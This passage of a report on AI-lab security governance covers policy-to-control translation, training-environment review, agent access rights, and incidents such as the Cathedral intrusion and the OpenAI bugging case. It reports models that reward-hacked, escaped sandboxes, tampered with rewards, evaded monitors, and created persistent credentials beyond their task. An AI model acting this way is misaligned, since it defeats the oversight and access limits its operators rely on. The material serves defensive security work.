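Reading from right to left starts with what the machines do. Every connection the firewall permits should trace back to a standard, and from there to the policy. The connection to the package server has no standard behind it, so someone has to justify it or remove it. Tracing backwards also helps when the policy changes, because staff can see which controls no longer have a purpose.

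A serious limitation of the table is that it records only that a link exists, so somebody still has to judge whether the link is any good. The first row is complete, even though it contains the requirement with the loophole. Some industries therefore add a safety case, a structured argument for why the evidence is sufficient. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

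### Coverage and the arithmetic of chains

Coverage, the share of in-scope systems that have a working control, helps show how well a policy has been translated into practice. If a standard requires a firewall rule in 40 test environments and the rule works in 38, coverage is 38/40, or 95%.

This figure is accurate only if the list of systems is complete. If contractors run another ten environments that nobody has recorded and that lack the rule, true coverage is 38/50, or 76%. Coverage also counts every system equally, although one of the two unprotected environments may hold the company's most capable model. The figure also depends on how the company defines "working". With the original isolation check, it could report 100% coverage while every environment had a route out through the package server.

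Suppose protection depends on a chain of five links: the standard covers the model, the engineer follows the procedure, the firewall works, the monitor notices a problem, and the owner acts on the warning. If each link holds 95% of the time and the links fail independently, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. At least one link is broken almost a quarter of the time, even though each looks reliable by itself.

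Real failures are often not independent. A release deadline can lead the engineer to skip a check and the owner to dismiss a warning on the same day. One stolen administrator password can disable both the firewall and the monitor. If the same person wrote the firewall rule and its test, one misunderstanding will affect both. An attacker, or a model trying to escape, also looks for the weak link instead of testing links at random.

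Shared causes of failure do not necessarily make a chain less reliable when every link must hold. With five links that each hold 95% of the time, the whole chain would hold 95% of the time if the links always failed together, and 75% of the time if no two ever did. If the links failed independently, the figure would lie between the two.

Shared causes of failure do much more damage when the safeguards are backups, any one of which would be enough. Five independent backups that each fail 5% of the time would all fail together about three times in ten million, but if every failure had the same cause, that would rise to 5% of the time. A company that multiplies small failure rates to show that its layers of defence are safe should first explain why the layers would fail independently.

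### Which norms can become rules

In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (April 2026), the independent researcher Koch argues that documents such as ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describe how to manage risk and assign accountability but are not specifications. They contain no language for writing machine-readable rules and no list of the actions such rules would govern. An organisation can therefore satisfy one of them while its AI agent runs without meaningful limits.

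Koch's method has five steps. The organisation extracts the objective from a framework or its own policy and rewrites it in a fixed form with seven parts, κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. It then judges whether software could enforce the rule while the agent is running, assigns the rule to a layer of the system, and names the evidence and the owner. The table shows this form for Koch's example, a rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders, and for the improved isolation rule.

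| Part | Purchasing rule | Isolation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actor (a) | Purchasing agent | Model under test |
| Action (x) | Create a purchase order | Open a network connection |
| Resource (r) | Vendor record | Any system outside the environment |
| Precondition (φ) | The vendor is on the approved list | The owner has listed and tested the connection |
| Decision (δ) | Allow or deny | Allow or deny |
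| Evidence (ε) | Signed record of the decision | Firewall log |
| Owner (o) | Procurement department | Head of evaluation infrastructure |

Governance, the first of four layers, sets aims, thresholds and exceptions. Design limits the agent's tools and permissions, and operational controls check its actions as they happen. Assurance covers audits and reviews afterwards. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a human by default.

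A rule is suited to enforcement during operation if it is clear-cut, software can observe the relevant facts before the action, and a later review would come too late. The rule must also be tolerable in practice, and monitoring can use a lot of compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

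In Koch's case study of a purchasing agent, three of five requirements pass this test easily: the vendor list, human approval for purchases above €5,000, and access only to the systems the agent needs. The fourth, that all changes be attributable and replayable, needs logging during operation and review afterwards. The fifth is that the ranking of suppliers should stay "fair, explainable, and contestable", which Koch considers too open-ended for an automatic check. Proportionality, acceptability to people and impact on society are hard to check automatically for the same reason. Koch would handle such norms through careful design, periodic audits and human review. A company could cap each supplier at 30% of orders, but it would then be enforcing the cap, which might itself be unfair.

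Most security requirements take little judgement to apply, but those with words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" take more. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and a person has to decide what is sufficient.

The method is a sensible way to review a design, but Koch has not tested it in a real organisation and relied on public summaries of the ISO documents. Its fixed form alone would not have revealed the problem with the package server. The company could have entered "the internet" as the resource, filled in the other six parts and produced the same flawed rule. Koch does suggest asking whether a control has narrowed a broad requirement into a misleading one. To answer that, someone has to compare the finished rule with the policy's aim, preferably someone who did not write the rule.

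### When the development team does the translating

The people who run the systems have much of the knowledge needed to translate a policy. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied what happens when such people do part of this work themselves, focusing on the "last mile" between an organisation's policies and its developers' daily practice. They studied a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. It was already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, and was preparing for EU AI Act requirements that did not yet apply to its products.

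Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer, an arrangement known as insider action research. He extracted 14 requirements from the Act and adapted them with the chief technology officer. In November 2025, eight staff members spent 90 minutes comparing the requirements with their current work, proposing ways to meet them, and ranking the proposals by impact and effort. The researchers surveyed the participants before and after the session, and an outside facilitator took notes. The proposals then became a 12-month plan and ordinary tickets in the company's project software.

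The researchers found that some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. The Act's logging rule, for example, called for the kind of tool that would also help them trace customers' errors. Other requirements described existing practice, so the team only had to document it. The developers saw the rest, including technical documentation and formal risk management, as paperwork for auditors and ranked them as high effort and low impact.

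The eight-week follow-up covered three tasks. Two developers installed the logging system in about 32 hours. They hit a technical obstacle on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer's deadline was near. The system worked, but it recorded which client organisation had used the AI, not which person. The Act requires some high-risk systems to log the people who verify results, so the translation was incomplete even for the requirement the team liked best. Checking that users knew they were dealing with AI took two hours and led to no product changes. Architecture diagrams took about eight hours, and the developers judged their value beyond compliance "negligible".

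Much of the security evidence in a traceability table exists so that someone else can verify the work, and these developers tended to treat that kind of requirement as box-ticking. It may help to choose records that the team also needs. In the isolation example, a log of blocked connections would help testers find out why a task failed, so they would have a reason to notice if the log stopped working.

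The evidence for the workshop itself is limited. Two participants wrote that they now saw governance more favourably, but seven of the eight agreed afterwards that it competes with product quality for time and resources. The participants were answering a colleague responsible for governance, in a small company whose leadership already supported the work. One complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing", even after Jarvers had simplified them. The researchers also did not establish that the team's proposals would satisfy the law. Developers know best how their systems work, but they can all misread a requirement in the same way. A workshop of network engineers might well have agreed that "isolation" means no direct internet connection.

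## Rules for model development and training

A policy on model development might only commit the company to developing its models securely and make the head of research accountable. Software companies have long had standards that turn such a commitment into specific rules. Engineers must review each other's code before it joins the shared codebase and check where imported components come from. Change control requires a request, an approval and a record for every change to a production system. Training a model needs the same rules, extended to data and scoring, because these also shape what the finished model does.

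Anthropic's policy in May 2025 called for "lifecycle security", or securing the systems and software used to develop models so that only trusted code and hardware went into them. In its report on activating the ASL-3 protections that month, Anthropic described the rules that implement this policy. For repositories that hold model weights or security infrastructure, some changes need additional reviews, engineers must sign each change cryptographically, and designated teams own the critical parts of the code. The company also scans the outside software it depends on.

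Engineers can follow these rules and auditors can check compliance. However, the rules implement a standard on the theft of weights, and the stricter rules for code changes apply to only two kinds of repository. The tasks on which a model trains are neither weights nor security infrastructure, so a company could follow all of these rules and still train its model on a badly broken task.

### One NIST practice as a procedure

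NIST's guidance covers more of the development process. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends the agency's general guide for software developers to AI. It recommends verifying the origin and integrity of training data before use, and recording which data has no known origin. Code review should include the code for AI models, and organisations should scan the models for malware and backdoors. They should also store reward models, which score a model's output during training, separately from the models and data.

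Booth and colleagues call the profile a starting point and "not a checklist". One high-priority task, PW.4.4, is to verify the integrity, provenance and security of acquired models, datasets and reward models before using them. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 50,000 programming problems from an outside vendor. Its standard could read:

> No team may use an outside dataset, model or reward model in training until a data engineer from another team has verified its source, confirmed that the files are unaltered and scanned them for malicious content. Using any item of unknown origin requires approval from the head of training. The head of training infrastructure is responsible for this standard.

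The procedure then has five steps:

1. At least three working days before the training run, the requesting team files a request that names the vendor, the version and the origin of each part of the dataset.
2. Within one working day, the data engineer on duty downloads the files to storage that the training computers cannot reach. The engineer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the files change, and compares it with the one the vendor sent separately.
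3. The engineer scans the files for malware, reads 200 randomly chosen problems and attaches the results to the request.
4. If a check fails, the engineer deletes the files and tells the requesting team the same day. If the origin of any part is unknown, the engineer sends the request to the head of training.
5. Once the dataset has passed and has any approval it needs, the engineer enters its hash in the register of approved components.

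The control is the program that launches training runs. It computes the hash of every outside component and does not start the run if any hash is missing from the register. A vendor's update changes the hash, so the updated component has to go through the procedure again.

Reading a random sample of problems catches common faults much better than rare ones. If a share p of the problems is bad, a sample of n contains at least one bad problem with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a sample of 200, that probability is 87% if one problem in a hundred is bad, but only 18% if one in a thousand is. The engineer must also recognise a bad problem when reading it.

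### Why a faulty training environment is a security matter

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reinforcement learning environment consists of the tasks, the software the model works in, and the grader. In an example from Epoch AI, a research organisation, the model has to build a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution.

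If the grader checked only the grand total, the model could type in that one number and earn full marks. Earning the reward without doing the task is called reward hacking. An environment can also be faulty if the task is impossible to solve honestly, or if a misconfiguration gives the model access it should not have.

This is at least a quality problem, because the model doesn't learn to use spreadsheets. It becomes a security problem if the model learns more generally to get around obstacles. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of this, in which the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its real environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked internal and third-party systems, and tampered with its own reward. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring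 to cheat. The model had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models did not either.

The experiment is good evidence that reward hacking can cause such behaviour, but not that it caused any particular incident. Anthropic concentrated known faults in one training run, and another AI model simulated the results of every action. Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws in its environments contributed to the incidents in its cybersecurity tests that summer, though it does not consider them the sole cause. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also identified its reinforcement learning environments as a source of its problems.

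None of this requires an attacker. The procedure for outside components checks mainly for tampering, so a faulty training environment built by an honest colleague would pass easily, because its origin is known, its files are unaltered and it contains no malware. Training environments therefore need their own approval standard, under which reviewers check whether a model could score well by doing the wrong thing.

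### Anthropic's freeze in spring 2026

Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack rewards. From that model onward, it built tools to monitor undesirable behaviour in reinforcement learning. These grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of all environments before and during training runs.

In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments. Booth and colleagues recommend setting criteria for such a rollback in advance.

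By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each one that the automated review flagged, and faults were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them.

The company also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, in some runs. Developers can read this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the grader also has access to it, training may teach the model to hide its actual reasoning, so Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning from the grader. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that the error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error had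 affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the models' reasoning.

Anthropic traced the exposure to several misconfigurations, and found other problems in code that had grown messy over time. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the underlying software. Environments and rewards now had to meet an agreed specification, which included technical measures to keep the chain of thought away from training. Environment owners used the pause to test and repair their work. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to be re-certified before it could be used in another training run.

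During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after they were repaired. In the same month, it moved staff to security work and reduced standing access to sensitive systems.

### Three breaks and their remedies

Anthropic's review procedure depended on human judgement, and there came to be more environments than people could review. The freeze stopped new work from arriving and gave the owners time for repairs, but a freeze alone clears a backlog without slowing the growth of the next one. The specification and the rebuilt review are more likely to have a lasting effect, provided that they reduce the number of faults in each environment or the time it takes to check one. Anthropic has not published figures on either.

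A review queue does less harm if unreviewed environments cannot enter training, because a shortage of reviewers then delays the work instead of weakening the check. Anthropic took this approach after its summer incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company paused higher-risk environments for several weeks. Some were still waiting for manual review on 31 August.

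Anthropic prohibited training on the chain of thought but had no technical control to enforce this, and its software allowed graders to read the chain of thought. The new specification includes technical measures to address this gap, which Anthropic says reduce the risk but do not remove it.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that an earlier, separate error had exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning. Redwood, an AI safety research group, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process then. It speculates that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake, which in this report's terms would mean the prohibition had no control owner.

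Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in the earlier models should have taken a few person-hours. An inspector could have read 100 random samples of what the graders received. At a rate of 8%, the formula above gives a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) that at least one sample would contain an exposed chain of thought. For the earlier error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, the chance would have been below 1%. Redwood also suggests an automated test that alters only the reasoning and checks whether the score changes. This would be the better control because it can run on every environment before training. Redwood adds that Anthropic was not relying much on readable reasoning in its safety case at the time, and may take more care over the measures it does rely on.

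In some cases the monitors correctly flagged an environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false positive, so the flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have.

Anthropic does not say how often this happened or why, but a hypothetical example shows how it can happen. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and a monitor flags 90 of the faulty ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Half of the flags are false, so a busy reviewer gets used to dismissing them. If reviewers dismiss a fifth of the valid flags, the company catches 72% of the faulty environments instead of 90%.

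Re-certification can fail in the same way if the certifier wrongly overrules a warning. Anthropic's remedy was to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expected to work with environment owners to make the monitors more precise. This work was still under way at the end of August. Requiring a second person to confirm each dismissal would be a stronger control, but it would take more of the reviewers' time.

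Some flawed environments also escape detection altogether. In the April update, Anthropic reported that a key part of its training monitor reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. When Mythos Preview could repeatedly rewrite the transcripts and read the monitor's reasoning between attempts, about 40% of the hacks it worked on fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. It had not measured how well the checks it runs before training worked. In a later account of the summer's incidents, the company wrote that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

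### Code review when AI writes the code

Code review now has the same shortage of human attention. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Clinton, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, so reading every line would leave them little time for other work.

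The older rules were designed for code written by people. In 2023 Anthropic called for "two-party control" over all systems involved in developing and training frontier models, comparing it to a vault that needs two people with two keys. In April 2026 the company still reported that humans reviewed code before it entered shared codebases. Clinton describes a different arrangement, in which Anthropic reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". It sorts its codebase by risk and keeps strict human approval for some parts. In the rest, several AI agents, each with a narrow focus, review changes alongside conventional scanning tools. The system logs each approval with its reasons, and people check a sample weighted towards risky changes.

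In SP 800-218A, Booth and colleagues make no distinction between human-written and AI-generated code because they assume all code needs evaluation before use. They let each organisation choose between human review and automated analysis of code, but for design they recommend both automated checks and review by a qualified person who had no part in the work. Anthropic departs from that recommendation for some projects. According to Clinton, a team may approve its own project if Claude rates the risk as low enough.

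Clinton's evidence for automated review is encouraging but incomplete. The share of code changes that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and the current checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site, but Clinton gives no comparable figure for human reviewers. Clinton also argues that separate agents do not share biases and blind spots. This seems too strong if the agents run on the same model, because a weakness in that model could affect both the agent that wrote the code and all the agents reviewing it. Anthropic tests new AI reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them, which is a better basis for trust than the number of agents.

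If people read a random 2% of the changes that automated reviewers approve, they can estimate how often the reviewers make mistakes, but any harmful change the reviewers approved has a 98% chance of going unread. Weighting the sample by risk helps only if the system recognises which changes are risky. Human approval of each change still makes sense for training code, graders and security controls.

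Anthropic used to find its secure coding guidelines difficult to enforce. It now puts them in instruction files that Claude reads as it writes code, and updates the relevant file whenever an agent discovers a new type of bug. This makes the guidelines much easier to apply, but anyone who can edit a file can change thousands of later pieces of code, so the files need the same change control as the code.

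A company can also meet its old review standard without getting the protection the standard was meant to provide. Suppose the standard reads, "Someone other than the author must approve each change." An engineer tells an agent what to build, the agent writes the code, and the engineer approves it. The agent is the author, so the engineer has complied, but no second person has checked for carelessness or malice. For critical code, a better standard would read, "A named person who neither wrote the change nor directed the agent that wrote it must approve it."

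## Access rights for people, services and AI agents

A rule that a second person must approve each change to training code achieves little if someone else can edit the code without approval. Such rules depend on access rights, which determine who can read a file, run a program or enter a room. The usual policy is least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its task needs. An administrator can't apply that policy until someone decides what access each task needs, how long it should last, and who may approve it.

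### From the policy to a working grant

Companies usually begin with roles, which are named sets of permissions. An "evaluation engineer", for example, might be able to start tests and read their results but not copy model weights. With roles, managers don't have to judge each permission for each person. But roles tend to accumulate permissions. When one engineer needs something extra, adding it to the role is quicker than making a separate grant, and everyone else in the role gets it too.

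For its most sensitive files, an AI developer might add this standard:

> No person or program may have permanent access to model weights. Anyone whose role allows it may request access for one stated purpose, for up to four hours. Two approvers other than the requester must agree. The head of infrastructure security is responsible for this standard and reviews the lists of roles and approvers every three months.

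Under the procedure, an engineer files a request that names the model, the purpose and the hours of access. Once two approvers agree, the access system issues a temporary credential, logs what the engineer does with it, and cancels it when those hours end.

The time limit greatly reduces how long accounts can open the weights. If 20 engineers have permanent access, their accounts can open the weights for a combined 175,200 hours a year (20 × 8,760). If each engineer instead has two four-hour sessions a month, the total is 1,920 hours, or about 1% as much. A password stolen at a random moment probably won't open the weights. The thief could still wait for the next session or file a false request, which is one reason to require approval as well.

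Requiring more than one person to approve a request also protects against insiders. Suppose each of the 20 engineers has an independent 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights. The chance that at least one is willing is 18%, but the chance that at least two are is only 1.7%. With five engineers, the figures fall to 4.9% and 0.1%. The benefit disappears if approvers agree to every request without reading it, because a thief then needs no accomplice.

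Removing access is harder than granting it, especially when someone changes jobs within the company. A new employee will report a missing permission, but nobody complains when someone moves from evaluations to product design and keeps the old permissions, because everything still works. An employee who has moved three times may hold the permissions for four jobs.

Periodic review should catch this, but a manager who receives a list of 300 permissions with cryptic names will be tempted to confirm them all. Showing when the person last used each permission helps, as does removing any that has gone unused for, say, 60 days unless the manager gives a reason to keep it.

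### Access at RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels. Access controls have to do more at each higher level because the attackers are stronger. In its summary of the same name, Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights.

Basic controls may be enough against the amateurs of level 1. Another RAND document lists two for model weights. The first is to encrypt the weights and restrict them to authorised staff, and the second is to base that access on roles and privileges. Both are sensible at any level, but they do little to stop authorised staff from stealing the weights.

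That thief first counts as a threat at level 3, which covers organised cybercriminals and insiders, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Approval by several people, a short list of authorised staff, and logs that those staff cannot alter make more sense against an insider than a stricter password rule.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls for level 5, where the attackers are the most capable states. The controls build on NIST's catalogue. The section on *Security Architecture* puts every system with direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", a zone with additional isolation inside an already secure network. Research that doesn't need the weights can continue in the wider network, including from remote sites. This applies least privilege to whole networks, since most staff would have no route to the weights.

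There is little public evidence of which security levels developers have reached. The speaker in *Security* said that developers do not publish their levels and that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND has since extended the levels to algorithmic insights, the ideas and methods behind a model, and writes that the measures at lower levels resemble good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". The *SL5 Standard* aims for level 5 by 2028 or 2029 and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff that take years to plan, which suggests it assumes that no one is close. These are estimates and plans, not audits of developers' access controls.

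### Why rules for employees fit machines badly

An access standard written for employees relies on each person having one account, a manager, a job title and eventually a last day at work. A machine identity, an account or credential used by software rather than by a person, may have none of these.

Programs often share a credential because creating another takes time. The log then records which credential opened a file but not which program used it, and cancelling the credential stops every program that depends on it. OpenAI's July 2026 incident also involved a shared credential. Programs' accounts are also easier to overlook than employees' accounts. When an employee resigns, the personnel department's record prompts someone to close the account, but the department keeps no record of a program that runs nightly backups. The periodic review has the same gap, because each manager receives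 a list of staff, and a program whose creator left two years ago may not be on any manager's list.

Many AI agents run under a user's own account and inherit all of that user's permissions. Employees rarely use most of their permissions, because they work from habit, have limited time and could lose their jobs for misuse. An agent can try hundreds of routes in an hour when something blocks its task, so a permission that the user has forgotten may become a serious risk. Anthropic reported that by April 2026 its internal use of autonomous agents had reached a scale that "traditional access and monitoring approaches weren't built for".

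In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein advises companies to prepare for an agent that escapes and logs in to other systems by knowing what agents can reach, controlling their credentials and monitoring outgoing traffic. The firm contrasts that case with one of Anthropic's incidents, in which a model put a package in a public software registry and 15 systems unknown to the model downloaded it. One of them, a security company's malware scanner, ran the code, which then sent out the company's credentials. A list of the systems that the agent could log in to would not have included any of the 15. An access standard for agents should therefore cover permission to publish something that other machines will run as carefully as it covers credentials.

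### One agent, one task

Suppose a developer on an evaluation team asks a coding agent to fix a test that fails at random. The agent needs permission to edit one code repository and permission to run its tests, but it works under the developer's account, which has 14 permissions. The 12 it doesn't need for this task include reading old test transcripts, starting jobs on the computing cluster and creating service accounts (accounts for programs).

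To run the test overnight, the agent creates a service account, gives it access to the cluster and the transcripts, and saves the key in a configuration file. By morning the test has passed, so the developer accepts the repair and closes the session, but the service account is still active and its key still works.

Every step in the company's ordinary access review depends on an event that did not happen or happened to someone else.

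| Step | What sets it off for an employee | What happened here |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A manager asks for access | The agent already had the developer's access, so nobody asked |
| Approval | A request reaches the system's owner | There was no request to approve |
| Expiry | The grant reaches its end date | The service account has no end date |
| Periodic review | The manager receives a list of the employee's permissions | The list shows the developer's 14 permissions, all correct, and omits the service account |
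| Change of job | The personnel record changes | The developer changes teams and loses the old permissions, but the service account keeps its own |
| Departure | The personnel department reports a last day | The company closes the developer's account but not the service account |

The log is little help because it attributes everything the agent did that night to the developer. The standard failed because it covers "employees and contractors" but not AI agents, so nobody disobeyed it.

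A better standard would give the agent its own identity for the task, with the two permissions it needs, an expiry time that evening and the developer as its named owner. It would also bar agents from creating accounts, and require every machine identity to be closed or reassigned when its owner leaves. The drawback is that somebody must work out which permissions each kind of task needs. If those permissions are too narrow, the agent will keep failing and developers will go back to letting it use their own accounts.

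### Anthropic's hardening programme

Anthropic made a large effort to reduce such access in early April 2026, around the time it froze its training environments. Its security team directed a company-wide programme that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. In August, Anthropic gave its reasons: its exposure was growing faster than its defences, Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and new infrastructure was appearing faster than a security team of fixed capacity could keep up with.

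The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. A connection that nobody has thought about therefore fails instead of staying open, and whoever needs it has to ask for it, which leaves a record. The block also makes it harder for a thief with a valid credential to get anything out.

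Anthropic made two other changes that directly concern machine identities. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate, so a program cannot obtain data merely by being on the internal network. The company also retired some shared internal services and old configurations.

About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria are a good idea because they tie the end of a programme to a result. With a fixed end date, a team can return to its old work while the accounts are still in place.

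Anthropic has not published the criteria or said how many accounts it removed, so outsiders can't tell how much standing access fell or whether it has risen since. Anthropic did acknowledge that the programme did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

### Access through a supplier

On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers test its systems and report flaws. As Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, the agents exploited third-party software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, details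 of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed the entry but said it affected a limited set of systems. A company spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. The company had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

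凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), in Chinese, is the fullest retelling of The Washington Post's original story. According to the article, Anthropic said that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The researchers reached some business contact details and basic user account records, but no customer conversations, model code or weights. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

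Both companies have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to the government and businesses, and Anthropic has customers to reassure. But they largely agree on the main facts. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's invitation. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem. He considered outside applications a difficult risk for every company, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

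Standards written for employees rarely foresee how outside software gets access. For example, a sales team buys a tool that summarises customer calls, and an employee clicks "allow" to connect it to the company's calendar and messages. The tool now has a lasting credential that works even when the employee is logged out. Anyone who finds a flaw in the supplier's software may be able to use that credential. Neither company has named the products or the flaws, so it is unclear whether Cathedral's agents got in this way, but any connected product has the same weakness.

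Anthropic's spring programme concentrated on systems with "model weights or customer data". Customers' contact details in a sales tool are customer data in the ordinary sense, but an engineer could easily take the phrase to mean only conversations with Claude. Public information does not show whether Anthropic's standard left these tools out, which would be a failure of coverage, or included them but staff did not apply it, which would be a failure of operation.

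A standard can cover suppliers by treating each of their connections as a machine identity with an owner in the company, a list of permissions and an expiry date. It should also require a quick way to disconnect a supplier's product. Anthropic evidently had one, since it disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

Information held by a supplier can help an intruder even if the supplier has no connection to the organisation's systems. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that outsiders found the restricted model by guessing its online location, based on Anthropic naming formats they knew from a breach at the recruitment company Mercor.

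### The recording device at OpenAI

Access controls for computers also don't stop someone from listening to a conversation. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises a criminal complaint about an audio recorder that OpenAI staff found on 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had installed it around 28 September, and its contents were encrypted. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October.

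According to the complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. The room had no camera until OpenAI added one after the listening device was found. The new camera filmed him entering and checking behind the television. He had also used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

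凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports that the engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. On 24 November a judge granted bail of $1 million. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that nobody should presume the investigation is complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

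Even if the engineer is innocent, someone hid a recorder in a room where executives discussed confidential research, and it stayed there for about two days. OpenAI's rule about who could use the room did not prevent this. RAND warns that algorithmic insights are harder to protect than weights because they exist in documents, code and people's heads, and can leak through conversations or visible screens. Least privilege for such information has to cover rooms and calendars as well as files. Many companies let all staff see most calendars because it makes meetings easier to arrange, and few would want to give that up, so checking sensitive rooms for devices may be more practical than restricting calendars.

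The case provides almost no evidence about how well OpenAI protects its weights. Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with trying to copy them, so the lack of any sign of theft does not mean that the controls stopped an attempt. OpenAI found the device quickly and identified a suspect within days, which suggests that it investigated well, but one discovery is not enough to estimate how many other devices a company might miss.

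In an earlier insider case, prosecutors said a Google engineer had moved over 14,000 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reported. By their account, he avoided Google's monitoring by copying text and diagrams into a notes application on his work laptop and exporting them. Narrower permissions might have reduced what he could open, but they could not have protected documents he needed for his job. To protect those, a company has to control what people do with the information after opening it.

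## Data handling, from classification to daily use

Rules on what people may do with information after opening it usually start with a policy of protecting information according to its sensitivity. A classification standard defines the classes and names who assigns them, normally the manager responsible for the information. Handling rules, which are also part of the standard, set requirements for each class. Procedures then give the steps for storing, sharing, keeping and deleting it. A typical scheme might look like this:

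| Class | Example | Who may receive it | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Press release | Anyone | No limit |
| Internal | Staff handbook | Employees and contractors | Until a new version replaces it |
| Confidential | Supplier contract | Named teams, and outsiders under a confidentiality agreement | Seven years after the contract ends |
| Restricted | Model weights | Named people, with approval for each use | Until the owner orders deletion |

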